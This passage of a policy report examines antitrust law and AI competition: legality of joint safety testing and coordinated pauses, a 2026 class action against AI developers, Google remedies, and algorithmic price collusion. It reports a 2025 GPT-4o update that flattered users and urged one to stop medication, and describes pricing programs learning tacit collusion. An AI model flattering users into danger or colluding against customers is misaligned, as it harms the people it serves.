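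Other episodes show that competition is intense, but not that it made anyone less careful, because they don't reveal what happened to safety testing. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) notes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, launched its AI search engine in February 2023 with the words "A race starts today". In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important tests, and moved staff and computing power from planned products to the response.

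There is less evidence that safety wins customers. The best candidate is Anthropic, which has made safety part of its reputation and had the largest share of business use in Besanson's 2026 figures. But its models were also among the best at programming, so it is hard to tell how many customers came for safety. In a clearer example, an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model flatter users and encourage dangerous ideas, including telling one user to stop taking prescribed medication. After complaints, OpenAI withdrew the update within days and called the problem a "blind spot". Users had noticed this problem and could have switched to another company's model, but they would not notice a model becoming better at helping to design a virus.

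In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer becomes less careful as its lead shrinks, but Anthropic's six-week delay came while Google was catching up. A company may value safety for its own sake, or it may accept a short delay to show Congress that it means what it says. A better test would be whether Anthropic keeps its 14-day wait before using new models for research if a competitor without one overtakes it.

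## What rivals may already agree on under antitrust law

Under current US law, AI developers can probably warn each other about attacks, test each other's models and write common safety standards without special permission, provided that they leave out prices, customers and release plans. Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, thinks they have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. But an agreement to develop AI more slowly is much riskier legally, and only Congress could reliably protect it.

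Suppose developer A discovers in testing that its new model can take over a hospital's computer network without human help. A could then make any of these agreements with its rival, B.

| Agreement | What A and B would do | Position under US law |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat sharing** | A sends B details of the attack so that B can block it | Very probably legal |
| **Joint testing** | Each tests the other's models for the same ability | Probably legal |
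| **Common standards** | Both add certain safeguards before releasing any model with that ability | Probably legal if each sets its own timetable |
| **Shared auditor** | Both hire the same auditor, and both pause if either's model fails | Uncertain |
| **Binding pacing agreement** | Both sign a contract to stop training more capable models for six months | Probably illegal |

### Why courts condemn agreements to produce less

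An output restriction is an agreement between competitors to limit what they make, develop or sell. It can raise prices as surely as price fixing does. In the earlier example of monopoly pricing, two firms that agreed to make only 2 units each would raise the price from $2 to $6, even if they never discussed prices. US courts therefore usually treat output restrictions as illegal per se.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes two exceptions, which the Supreme Court set out in a 1984 case about televised college football. Courts may look more closely at an agreement if they have little experience of its type, or if the product could not exist without some cooperation, as with the rules of a sport. AI developers could point out that judges have no experience of agreements to slow AI. They would find it harder to claim that their products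 depend on such an agreement, because each company can build models by itself. Even if a court did look more closely, the developers could still lose, as the colleges did in the 1984 case.

Two other Supreme Court cases make it hard to defend an output restriction on grounds of safety or the public interest. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. It argued that low bids would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so defendants could not argue that it was bad in their industry. The argument fails even under the rule of reason, where a court considers an agreement's effects on competition,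 not on society in general.

In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), about 100 lawyers who defended poor people accused of crimes in Washington, D.C., refused to take new cases until the city raised their fees. They argued that low pay led to bad representation. The Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal per se, however worthy its aim. The comparison is imperfect because AI developers would not be holding out for higher fees. But Holland & Knight doubts that any safety justification would save an agreement that a court saw as a plain restriction of output.

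### Warnings, tests and standards

A's warning to B is the easiest case. In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the FTC said companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the statement covered information such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output, costs or business plans. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further and exempted these exchanges from antitrust law. However, Congress set the act to expire in 2025, so its protection depends on renewals.

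Both measures deal with threats to computer systems, so they would not clearly cover a warning that a model had helped somebody design a biological virus or had deceived its developer. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill that would exempt exchanges of information or assistance about any "frontier model risk". Felstead supports the bill.

Developers already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. ProMarket also mentions plans for a centre to share AI threat information across critical industries. But Just Security reports that fear of antitrust law has kept American developers from working together against distillation, in which one company trains a model on the answers of another company's model. Developers could probably share technical warnings about how copiers operate without breaking antitrust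 law. If two developers agreed not to serve a suspected copier, however, that would be a boycott, which courts usually treat as illegal per se. Distillation threatens the developers' profits as well as American security, so a court would have reason to ask whether the boycott was protecting profits or security.

Joint testing also has a precedent from 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection for this kind of work. It requires courts to judge joint research and testing under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the Justice Department and the FTC of their venture can limit any damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. Felstead thinks the act would probably cover companies that designed tests together or exchanged technical benchmarks.

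The act protects joint ventures only for work under a contract, which may leave out informal cooperation. It also excludes agreements that restrict what a participant sells, and exchanges of information about prices, sales or marketing that the research does not reasonably require. Testing unreleased models would do more for safety than testing public ones, but if B tested A's next model, B might learn how good it was and when it would come out. An independent tester could avoid most of this problem by telling B only whether A's model was dangerous.

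A common standard could require any model capable of attacking hospital networks to pass tests before release. Amodei's plan includes such checkpoints. Holland & Knight advises that a court would see a great difference between companies that promise to slow down together and companies that invest jointly in safety research while setting their own timetables. A checkpoint falls between the two, because a demanding standard delays every model that cannot yet meet it.

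Having an open standards organisation write the rules would help, because the research act has protected these organisations since 2004, though not the companies that take part in them. LawAI's *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* describes another possible route. The Supreme Court has sometimes applied the rule of reason to the standards of "learned professions", even where it would have condemned the same agreement between ordinary businesses. That route would suit an association of AI engineers better than a group of their employers.

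Companies may agree on a minimum standard of safety, but they should not agree not to exceed it. The European Commission fined several carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on technology to reduce emissions and agreed not to do better than the law required. Roger Alford, a former deputy head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, warns that AI developers could face a charge of "quality fixing" if they agreed not to introduce a safety measure, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*.

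### Pausing together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett (2023) designed the most detailed scheme for a joint pause, which they call coordinated pausing. As Felstead summarises it, the scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops work on similar models and does not publish the related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and also pause work on similar models.
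4. Researchers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume work once they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett consider four ways to bring this about, with very different legal risks. Under **voluntary pausing**, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps because the public expects it to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so a developer that truly decides alone does not violate it. Courts have also held that companies do not make an agreement merely by watching each other and acting alike. However, this approach may not lead any developer to pause. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause, but no developer stopped.

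With a **mutual auditor**, each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside evaluator. If A's model fails, the auditor tells both A and B to stop. The separate contracts may not help much, because courts can find an agreement between competitors who each deal with the same middleman. Felstead thinks the main difficulty is that a failure at A reduces what B can offer its customers. An independent auditor with objective tests and no discretion would give A and B an arguable case for the rule of reason. They would be safer still if the auditor could stop only the company whose model had failed, but B could then gain a lead while A paused.

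Under a **pausing agreement**, the developers promise each other to stop. Felstead considers the antitrust risk substantial because a court could treat their contract as a plain output restriction. A and B's promise to stop training for six months would be even riskier, because their pause would not depend on any model failing a test. A **legal requirement** to pause would carry no antitrust risk, since the companies would be obeying the law.

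OpenAI's charter shows how easily a company's own decision can become an agreement with a rival. In it, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but assisting the project would require a deal with the other developer. Felstead thinks a court might then find that the two had agreed to restrict output.

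The same problem affects any pause that is meant to last. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the features that make a pause work also prove there was an agreement. Suppose the contract allows A to inspect B's data centres and requires B to pay A $1 billion for resuming early. These terms give A a reason to trust B, but they also give a plaintiff written evidence of what the companies agreed, when the agreement began and how they enforced it. In the earlier example, where A tests only if it is more than 75% sure that B will, inspections could provide that assurance but would increase the companies' legal risk.

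### Is catastrophic risk different?

A court might be more sympathetic to AI developers than to engineers who did not want to compete on price. Felstead notes that the risks of frontier AI are catastrophic and widely spread, and fall mostly on people who are not party to any sale. A judge might therefore accept a pause that followed a failed test and had an outside monitor.

The engineers' case makes this argument harder to make than it looks. A falling bridge also hurts people who did not hire the engineer, and the Supreme Court said that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. Developers would have to persuade a court that the size or irreversibility of the danger makes a legal difference, a question no decision has settled so far.

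David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output and helps competition. Suppose a six-month pause would cost customers $10 billion by delaying better models, but would cut the chance of an accident that shuts down the industry from 10% to 5%. If a shutdown would cost customers $400 billion, the pause would save them an expected $20 billion, for an expected net gain of $10 billion. The companies could then defend the pause as good for their own customers, an argument the engineers' case allows.

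But suppose the accident would do $400 billion of harm to hospitals and patients and leave the industry running. The pause would still prevent an expected $20 billion of harm, but it would cost customers $10 billion and bring them no benefit as customers. Lawrence's argument would then fail, even though the public would have just as much reason to want the pause. The argument works best where an accident would ruin the industry, and there developers already have a strong interest in being careful.

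Lawrence also relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints. If competitors have a legitimate joint project, courts apply the rule of reason to restrictions reasonably necessary for it. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the campaign group Public Knowledge, thinks the developers hurt their case by talking about slowing down, when they could have emphasised joint work on safety procedures and treated later releases as a consequence. This would change more than the wording if the delay depended on the joint work. A court might well accept two developers holding back a model for two weeks while they finish a joint test. They would find it harder to explain why a joint test required a six-month halt to all training of more capable models.

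### How much official guidance can help

Until December 2024, companies could consult the Justice Department and FTC's 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines included "safety zones" for projects that the agencies would normally leave alone. One covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less, and another covered research projects if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. The Biden administration withdrew the guidelines without replacing them, and ITIF complains in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that this left companies without either zone. The administration had also withdrawn safety zones for sharing information in health care, which businesses in other industries had come to rely on.

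Restoring the old thresholds would do little for the leading AI developers. By Besanson's figures for business use, even OpenAI and Google, the smallest of the top three, together have 45% of the market. Two developers might qualify for the research zone if three others were doing comparable work. But a safety project would be useful because it included every leading developer, and it would then fail the test because no independent efforts would remain.

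The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026. ICLE asked them to restore the 20% zone and add a 25% zone for research, with a two-year grace period as in the EU. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), which generally opposes regulation, asked for a safe harbour specifically for AI safety and security. The Mercatus Center asked the agencies to confirm that safety testing and standards would normally be judged under the rule of reason. The last two requests would help the largest developers more than ICLE's would, because protection would depend on what the companies did together, not on their size.

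A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. The department relaunched this programme on 8 July 2026 with an "open invitation" to apply. Four weeks later it withdrew a letter it had given in 1987 to Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors. Lent and Schwartz (2026), in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, take the two events to show both the value and the limits of such guidance. The withdrawn letter had lasted 39 years, which suggests that these letters have some value, but a developer would be relying on one to protect a long-term safety project through several changes of government.

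The bigger limitation is that guidance covers only what the agencies will do. States and private plaintiffs can still sue, though a court may give the agencies' opinion some weight. Guidance could therefore encourage companies to cooperate where they would probably win in court anyway. It would do much less to reassure companies that signed a pacing agreement.

### A hearing in Europe

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly covers agreements that limit technical development, so a pacing agreement would be suspect in Europe too. But the EU has no exact equivalent of the American per se rule, because companies may try to prove that even a serious restriction meets the four conditions in Article 101(3).

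A and B would have to show that the pause promoted progress, and they could argue that safer AI counts as progress. They would also have to show that consumers got a fair share of the benefit. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines accept some benefits to society as a whole if the affected customers are largely among those who gain, and gain enough to make up for their losses. A pause that averted a catastrophe threatening everybody would fit this well, but one that averted a danger to a few hospitals would not. The pause would also have to be indispensable, which would be easier to prove if it ended when a model passed its tests instead of after a fixed six months. Finally, enough competition would have to survive. This may be the hardest condition to meet if every leading developer joined, because they would no longer compete to build the most capable model, though they would still compete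 on price and applications.

Companies would therefore have more room to argue for a pacing agreement under European law than under American law, though they would not necessarily get a better result. European law alone would be of little use to American companies, since they would still have to answer to American courts.

### The lawsuit against the developers

A US court may have to decide some of these questions in *Buist v. Anthropic*, the class action that four chatbot subscribers filed in California on 18 September 2026. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's company, which makes the Grok chatbot, under section 1 of the Sherman Act. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the subscribers claim that the companies agreed to slow down, making paid subscriptions less valuable. They argue that competitors may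 not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which closely follows the reasoning in the engineers' case. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

The subscribers treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as an offer and his rivals' public support as acceptance. They cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They also cite OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who confirmed three days after the essay that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

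*Chatbot subscribers accuse AI giants of antitrust law breach* (So, 2026) reports that the subscribers do not object to any company slowing down by itself, lobbying for regulation or asking for an exemption. They therefore have to prove that the companies reached an agreement. Stan reports that the complaint relies entirely on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. A court could not easily tell from Musk's comment, "Dario is right", what his company had promised to do. Lehane's statement is more useful to the subscribers because it describes rivals working together, but that work would probably be lawful if it consisted of testing or of sharing information about threats.

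Customers who sue would also have to prove a loss by comparing the models they got with those they would have got without the agreement, which is hard when models improve quickly anyway. But even a small loss per customer could be expensive for the companies. If a court found that 10 million people paying $20 a month had received 5% less value for a year, their loss would be $120 million, and triple damages would be $360 million.

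The early disputes were about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, and the subscribers opposed both in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to separate the company (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision did not settle whether there was an agreement or whether one would have been illegal.

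According to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026), eleven days after the lawsuit began, the government brought some of the defendants together under the White House accord to regulate themselves, but gave them no immunity.

### Guidance, an exemption or a law

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a politically mixed group of antitrust experts whether companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities need special protection. Hardly any wanted Congress to write an exemption. The most common answer was that existing law can deal with genuine safety cooperation but guidance would help. One expert asked for prompt review letters and warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another thought a standards organisation could handle such cooperation. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit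 coordination.

The experts disagreed more about why the law is adequate. Some trusted courts to tell careful safety agreements from cartels. One objected that agencies and judges would then have to weigh safety against lost competition, which they are not qualified to do and which the engineers' case may forbid. This expert still preferred guidance to an exemption, because the agencies could correct guidance more easily than Congress could amend a law.

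If that reading of the engineers' case is right, agency guidance cannot make a pacing agreement legally safe, because the agencies cannot overrule the Supreme Court. Felstead has suggested that Congress amend the research act to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and remain open to review. The amendment would remove the main legal obstacle to a shared auditor. It would cover A and B's general six-month stop only if they could tie it to such a danger.

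An exemption would also leave companies free to refuse a pause, as Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts they would if their own risk were low. Felstead considers a law that requires developers to stop at set capability levels the cleanest solution, though unlikely soon. One of the Chamber's experts reached a similar conclusion, although opposed to any exemption. The expert called for regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public.

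## Can antitrust cases and remedies work in time?

Leading AI developers release new models every few months, while a large monopoly case takes years. The US government's case against Google over internet search is the best test of whether antitrust can keep up. Generative AI, which writes text and makes images, became a mass product while the case was under way.

### Six years to open up search

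The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020. Google was paying companies such as Apple, Samsung and Verizon to make its search engine the default on phones and browsers. These payments reached $26 billion a year, and Apple received about $20 billion in 2022, according to the Justice Department's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026). Search engines use data on what people type and click to improve their results, so contracts that kept users away from Google's rivals also kept those rivals from improving. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in the text advertisements that appear with search results.

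| Date | Event | Months since the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | The government sues | 0 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 25 |
| August 2024 | Mehta rules that Google broke the law | 45 |
| September 2025 | Mehta decides on remedies | 58 |
| December 2025 | Final judgment | 61 |
| February 2026 | Limits on Google's contracts take effect | 63 |
| Late 2026 at the earliest | Rivals start to receive data | 73 or more |
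| January 2027 | Appeal hearing | about 75 |

If the government had sued OpenAI in January 2023 and moved at the same pace, it would have won its ruling in October 2026, after Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI.

Google filed its notice of appeal in January 2026 (PPC Land, *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*, 2026). It wants the appeals court to reverse both the ruling and the order to share data. The hearing is due in January 2027 (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026), and the losing side could then appeal to the Supreme Court.

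Much of the delay since the judgment has come from setting up a committee to supervise it. Mehta ordered a technical committee of five experts, paid for by Google, to advise on which rivals qualify for help and how to protect the data. The first three members did not start work until 30 March 2026, nearly four months after the judgment. They first had to negotiate their terms of service, confidentiality and legal protection, according to the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026). In mid-August the two sides were still considering how to protect the committee's staff from lawsuits. By the end of October Mehta was worried about how long the process was taking, according to *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (Koenig, 2026).

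### What the search remedy does about AI

Generative AI got little attention at the 2023 trial, but it dominated the hearing on remedies two years later. Mehta wrote that it had "changed the course of this case". It led him to extend the remedy to AI products, but also gave him a reason to make the remedy milder.

The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) sets three main limits on how Google can promote its AI products, such as its Gemini assistant, in the United States:

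- Google may not make a phone maker install them as a condition of getting its app store.
- It may not pay a phone maker or mobile carrier to keep out a competitor's AI product.
- Its deals for default placement must end after a year, and Apple and browser companies must be free to promote competitors.

AI companies that plan to compete in search can also buy information about the web pages in Google's index, and data on how people use its search engine, at the marginal cost of supplying it. For five years they can show Google's results as their own, for up to 40% of their US searches in the first year and a falling share after that. There is some evidence that extra users help a rival improve. Bing is the default search engine in Microsoft's Edge browser on Windows computers, and Mehta found that the added searches had brought Bing's quality on Edge nearly level with Google's.

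This may not be enough help. The Knight-Georgetown Institute thinks Mehta cut back the government's data-sharing plan so far that it may not work. Google's index appears to be at least ten times the size of its nearest rival's, and rivals will get a single snapshot of some facts about it. AI companies also want to use search results for "grounding", in which a model bases its answer on pages it has just looked up. Koenig (2026), in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*, reports that the technical committee told the court in November 2026 that Google could share its results with AI companies while blocking this use. A chatbot company that could display Google's results but not build answers from them would benefit much less from the remedy than an ordinary search engine would.

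The biggest dispute is over the payments. Google can keep paying to be the default as long as the deals are not exclusive. Mehta accepted that banning the payments could help restore competition but feared it would hurt the phone makers and browser companies that rely partly on the money. He also thought AI companies were in a better financial position to compete with Google than existing search engines were.

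A one-year limit may change little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Google earns 5 cents from each search on a phone and pays the phone maker 2 cents. A new AI search service earns only 2.5 cents per search because it has fewer advertisers. To match Google's payment, it would have to give up 80% of its revenue, while Google gives up 40%. The phone maker could switch every year, but Google could still afford to outbid the new service each time.

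The government has appealed the refusal to ban payments. It argues that a court must first make sure its remedy restores competition, and may consider hardship to others only when choosing between remedies that would work. It is no longer asking for the sale of Google's Chrome browser, which Mehta also refused to order. He said he might reconsider a payment ban if competition did not recover, but that would require another round of hearings, and the market would have changed again by then.

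### Conduct rules now or a break-up later

A second case against Google took less time and ended in a similar way. The government sued in January 2023 over the software websites use to sell ad space. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had forced publishers to use its ad server, DFP, to get access to AdX, its ad exchange. The government asked her to make Google sell AdX, publish the code that picks the winning ad, and sell the rest of DFP if necessary. On 2 September 2026 she rejected all three, according to PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026). She instead adopted most of the conduct rules the two sides had proposed, which change how the ad auctions work but not who owns them.

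The judge had worried about timing throughout. Digiday reports that she doubted anyone could predict the state of the market in three to five years, and that she expected a higher court to suspend a break-up while Google appealed. Rules of conduct could take effect during an appeal. She also saw no obvious buyer for AdX, because a company as large as Microsoft would face an antitrust review.

Suppose a monopoly costs the public $1 billion a year. Conduct rules would start after one year and remove half the harm, while a break-up would start after four years and remove all of it. Over five years, the rules would save $2 billion and the break-up $1 billion. Over ten years, the rules would save $4.5 billion and the break-up $6 billion. Both would save the same amount over seven years, so the choice depends on how long the monopoly would have lasted without intervention. By this reasoning, conduct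 rules suit AI models, where the leader can change in two years, and break-ups suit cloud computing, where the same companies have led for much longer.

But a court can order both rules of conduct and a break-up. Rules for the first four years and a break-up after that would save $7.5 billion over ten years, more than either alone. Delay is therefore a good reason to start with rules, but it is a weaker reason to refuse a break-up altogether than the lack of a buyer.

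Commentators disagreed about the result. Vasant (2026), in *Google adtech monopoly decision prioritizes speed to bolster competition*, expects the rules to bring competition sooner than a break-up could have. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, objects that both judges found Google had broken the law and then left it able to do so again. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in both cases. The Justice Department had warned that conduct rules would require Google to act against its own interests and turn the court into an "ad tech" bureaucracy. The search committee's slow start gives that warning some weight.

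A fast-changing market can also defeat a case completely. The FTC sued Meta in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. In November 2025 a judge ruled for Meta because the FTC had not shown that Meta still had a monopoly, given how much time people were spending on TikTok. The FTC's appeal is due for argument in January 2027. If courts took the same approach to AI, a developer that shut out one competitor could escape a remedy because a different one had since caught up.

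### Hiring a rival instead of buying it

Merger control should be the fastest tool, but a large company can often avoid it by hiring a smaller rival's staff and licensing its technology, as Cumulus might do with Larch. The licence fee gives the rival's investors some return. The rival still exists and keeps its shares and patents, so the companies can argue that they have nothing to notify, even though the rival can no longer build the next model.

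In March 2024, Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, a start-up that made a chatbot called Pi, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman. It also took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed the arrangement under its merger rules and cleared it. The European Commission also looked into it but never reached a decision. The EU's top court had just ruled, in a different case, that national authorities could not refer a merger to the Commission if they had no power to review it themselves.

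The British decision matters more for later deals than for this one, because the CMA established that hiring a team can count as a merger. The Commission's draft merger guidelines of April 2026 would make it easier to examine deals that remove a young competitor, and its officials are watching transfers of skilled AI staff. In the United States, Ferguson said in January 2026 that the FTC was looking at whether companies structured such deals to avoid notification. By late November, US enforcers had not acted against any such deal.

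Acting after a company has hired a rival's team may be of little use. A court can order a company to sell a factory, but it cannot order researchers to return to their old employer, and many of them would have no working company to return to. A duty to notify authorities before large team hires would let them act while the rival was still operating. But it would also burden researchers, who are free to change jobs, and companies that are running out of money and may have no better offer. A sensible rule would probably apply only when the hiring company also licenses the rival's technology or takes most of its staff at once.

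### Europe's advance rules

The EU's Digital Markets Act was supposed to avoid the delays of court cases by telling large platforms in advance what they must do. In *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies*, the economist Cristina Caffarra (2024) doubted that it would help much with AI. European regulators were already struggling to change the behaviour of the platforms it covered, none of which were cloud services.

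The Commission has since found a way to apply the Act to AI without amending it. None of Google's eight designated services, which include Search and the Android operating system, is an AI model, but as their owner Google has duties to competitors, which can include AI companies. In July 2026 the Commission spelled out two of those duties, as Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) describes. Google must let other companies' AI assistants use the Android features that Gemini uses, such as starting when the user speaks and taking actions inside other apps. It must also share anonymised search data with rival search services, including AI services that search the web.

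The terms of the data order are fairly generous. Rivals will get daily records for five years at prices based on cost, according to *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026). Google tried and failed to remove more than 90% of distinct queries from the data. Removing them would have hurt rivals badly, because a small search engine can learn common queries from its own users but sees too few of the rare ones. Google says the order endangers privacy because people search for things like their illnesses. The Commission's safeguards include removing exact times, blurring locations and allowing Google to filter out very long or uncommon queries.

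These orders took much less time than the American case. The Commission opened its proceedings in January 2026 and finished them in six months. The data order takes effect in January 2027 and the Android order in July 2027, according to Mint's *Google challenges EU search-data order* (2026). But Google has had to comply with the underlying duties since March 2024, so rivals will have waited 34 months for usable data and 40 months for the Android order to take effect. Google appealed both orders in September 2026 and asked the court to suspend them, which could add to the wait.

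Part of the problem is that the Act initially lets a platform decide how to comply. *Search remedies in Google antitrust case can work*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argues that Google used this freedom to undermine data sharing in Europe, and that the American committee is a better model because it puts the government and independent experts in charge. Both systems have been slow to start, however. The Commission can write a detailed order in six months but waited almost two years to begin, and the American court needed months to get its experts started after giving them control.

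The record on interoperability is worse. Mayer Brown counts 56 formal requests concerning one mobile platform, none of which had led to a working technical solution. The Commission nevertheless ended its first review of the Act in spring 2026 with plans to tighten enforcement. In July it fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services in search and restricting how app developers could direct customers to offers outside its app store.

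National authorities have sometimes been faster. In October 2025 Meta announced new terms for WhatsApp that would shut out other companies' general-purpose chatbots. Italy's competition authority was already investigating Meta for building its own AI assistant into the app. On 24 December, about ten weeks after the announcement, it ordered Meta to suspend the terms while the investigation continued. The Commission had by then opened its own case. Temporary orders like this are probably the best answer to the problem of speed. An authority can issue one before proving its whole case if it shows that there is good reason to suspect a violation and that waiting would do serious harm. The authority risks stopping a harmless practice, but it can lift the order later.

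Britain has used its own advance rules against Google's AI summaries, which answer a question above the list of websites. News publishers complain that the summaries use their work and take away their readers. Sabah's *İngiltere’den yapay zeka özetlerine kıskaç* reports that the CMA imposed new duties on Google, and that Google changed its reporting to publishers before the duties took effect. It also cites a study in which the top-ranked website got 58% fewer clicks on average when a summary appeared. Some of that gap may be because summaries appear mostly for simple questions, where people might not have clicked on a website anyway.

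### What past remedies did for innovation

The strongest evidence that an antitrust remedy can raise innovation comes from the telephone industry. In 1949 the US government sued AT&T, whose Bell System ran most American telephones, to separate it from Western Electric, the company that made its equipment. Under a 1956 settlement, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license all its existing patents, nearly 8,000, without charge.

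The economists Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler, Markus Nagler and Monika Schnitzer studied what happened next using patent citations, since a patent usually cites the earlier patents its invention builds on. They compared citations to Bell's patents with citations to other patents of the same age and in the same field that inventors had cited about as often before 1956. In the first five years after the settlement, other companies' citations to Bell's patents rose by about 17% relative to the comparison group. Most of the increase came from small and young companies.

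However, they found no such increase in telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. Bell still bought its equipment from Western Electric, so an inventor with a better telephone switch had almost nobody to sell it to. Free patents helped only where Bell did not control access to customers. If the Google remedy works the same way, the shared data will help AI companies build new products but do little for competition in search as long as Google can still outbid everyone to be the default search engine.

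Another remedy failed because nobody had a reason to use it. In 2004 the European Commission found that Microsoft had illegally tied its media player to Windows, and ordered it to offer a version without the player. Microsoft charged the same price for both. In its first months the new version sold fewer than 2,000 copies, compared with more than 35 million of the ordinary one. The American search judgment has a similar weakness. It lets Google supply search, its older voice assistant and its generative AI products in one software package, as long as phone makers can switch off the parts they decline. Phone makers will usually leave Gemini on if switching it off saves them no money.

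### Safety in the remedies

These remedies can address harms from control over access to customers or inputs. They could stop Google from using its control over phones to favour Gemini, and similar orders could stop a cloud company from withholding chips from a rival developer. None of the remedies requires a company to test a model for dangerous abilities or delay its release. A court in a monopoly case has to restore competition, so it could not easily add such a requirement. The remedies could also help other AI companies catch up with the leader, which would shorten the leads that give developers time for testing.

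The search judgment makes safety a condition for getting help. A competitor must meet data security standards, accept audits and pose no risk to US national security. The EU's Android order raises a harder safety question, because an assistant that can act inside other apps could be tricked into sending money to a thief. Google argues that opening these features weakens security, although it also has a commercial reason to say so.

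The American technical committee may be more useful as a model for safety policy than for its work on search. Its members are outside experts whom Google pays but does not control, and they have the right to demand internal company documents. Amodei wants a similar arrangement for embedded evaluators. The committee's first members spent more than two months negotiating the agreements they needed to begin work, and the terms for seeing Google's source code were still unsettled in May. A frontier developer can train and release a new model in that time, so a law that relies on evaluators should settle their access, confidentiality and legal protection before they are needed.

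## Can competition law reach collusion by AI systems?

Companies in many industries are starting to let AI systems set their prices. Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI tools for pricing, according to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). If competing companies' systems learn to keep prices high, customers overpay as they would under a cartel, but the companies may have made no agreement that a court could condemn.

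Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each owner knows that the other would match any price cut within the hour. Neither gains by cutting, so both may keep their prices high without speaking. Economists call this tacit collusion. US courts treat it as lawful, since a judge could not realistically order either owner to ignore the other's prices.

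### How a program learns to punish price cuts

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that software can learn tacit collusion by trial and error. The paper simulated markets in which each seller used a simple learning program called Q-learning, which works as follows:

1. The program keeps a table with a score for every price it could charge in every situation. A situation is the set of prices that the sellers charged last time. With two sellers and 15 possible prices, there are 225 situations and 3,375 scores.
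2. It usually charges the price with the highest score, but sometimes picks one at random as an experiment. The experiments become rarer over time.
3. After each period it updates the score of the price it charged:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ is the weight it gives to future profits.

In a hypothetical example, two sellers each earn $10 a day when both charge a high price and $6 when both charge a low one. If only one cuts its price, it earns $15 and the other earns $3. A program that counted only today's profit would cut its price. But if the rival responds with a low price for the next three days, the seller that cut earns $33 over four days instead of $40. The program's score for cutting comes to reflect these losses because each update includes the best score in the situation that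 follows.

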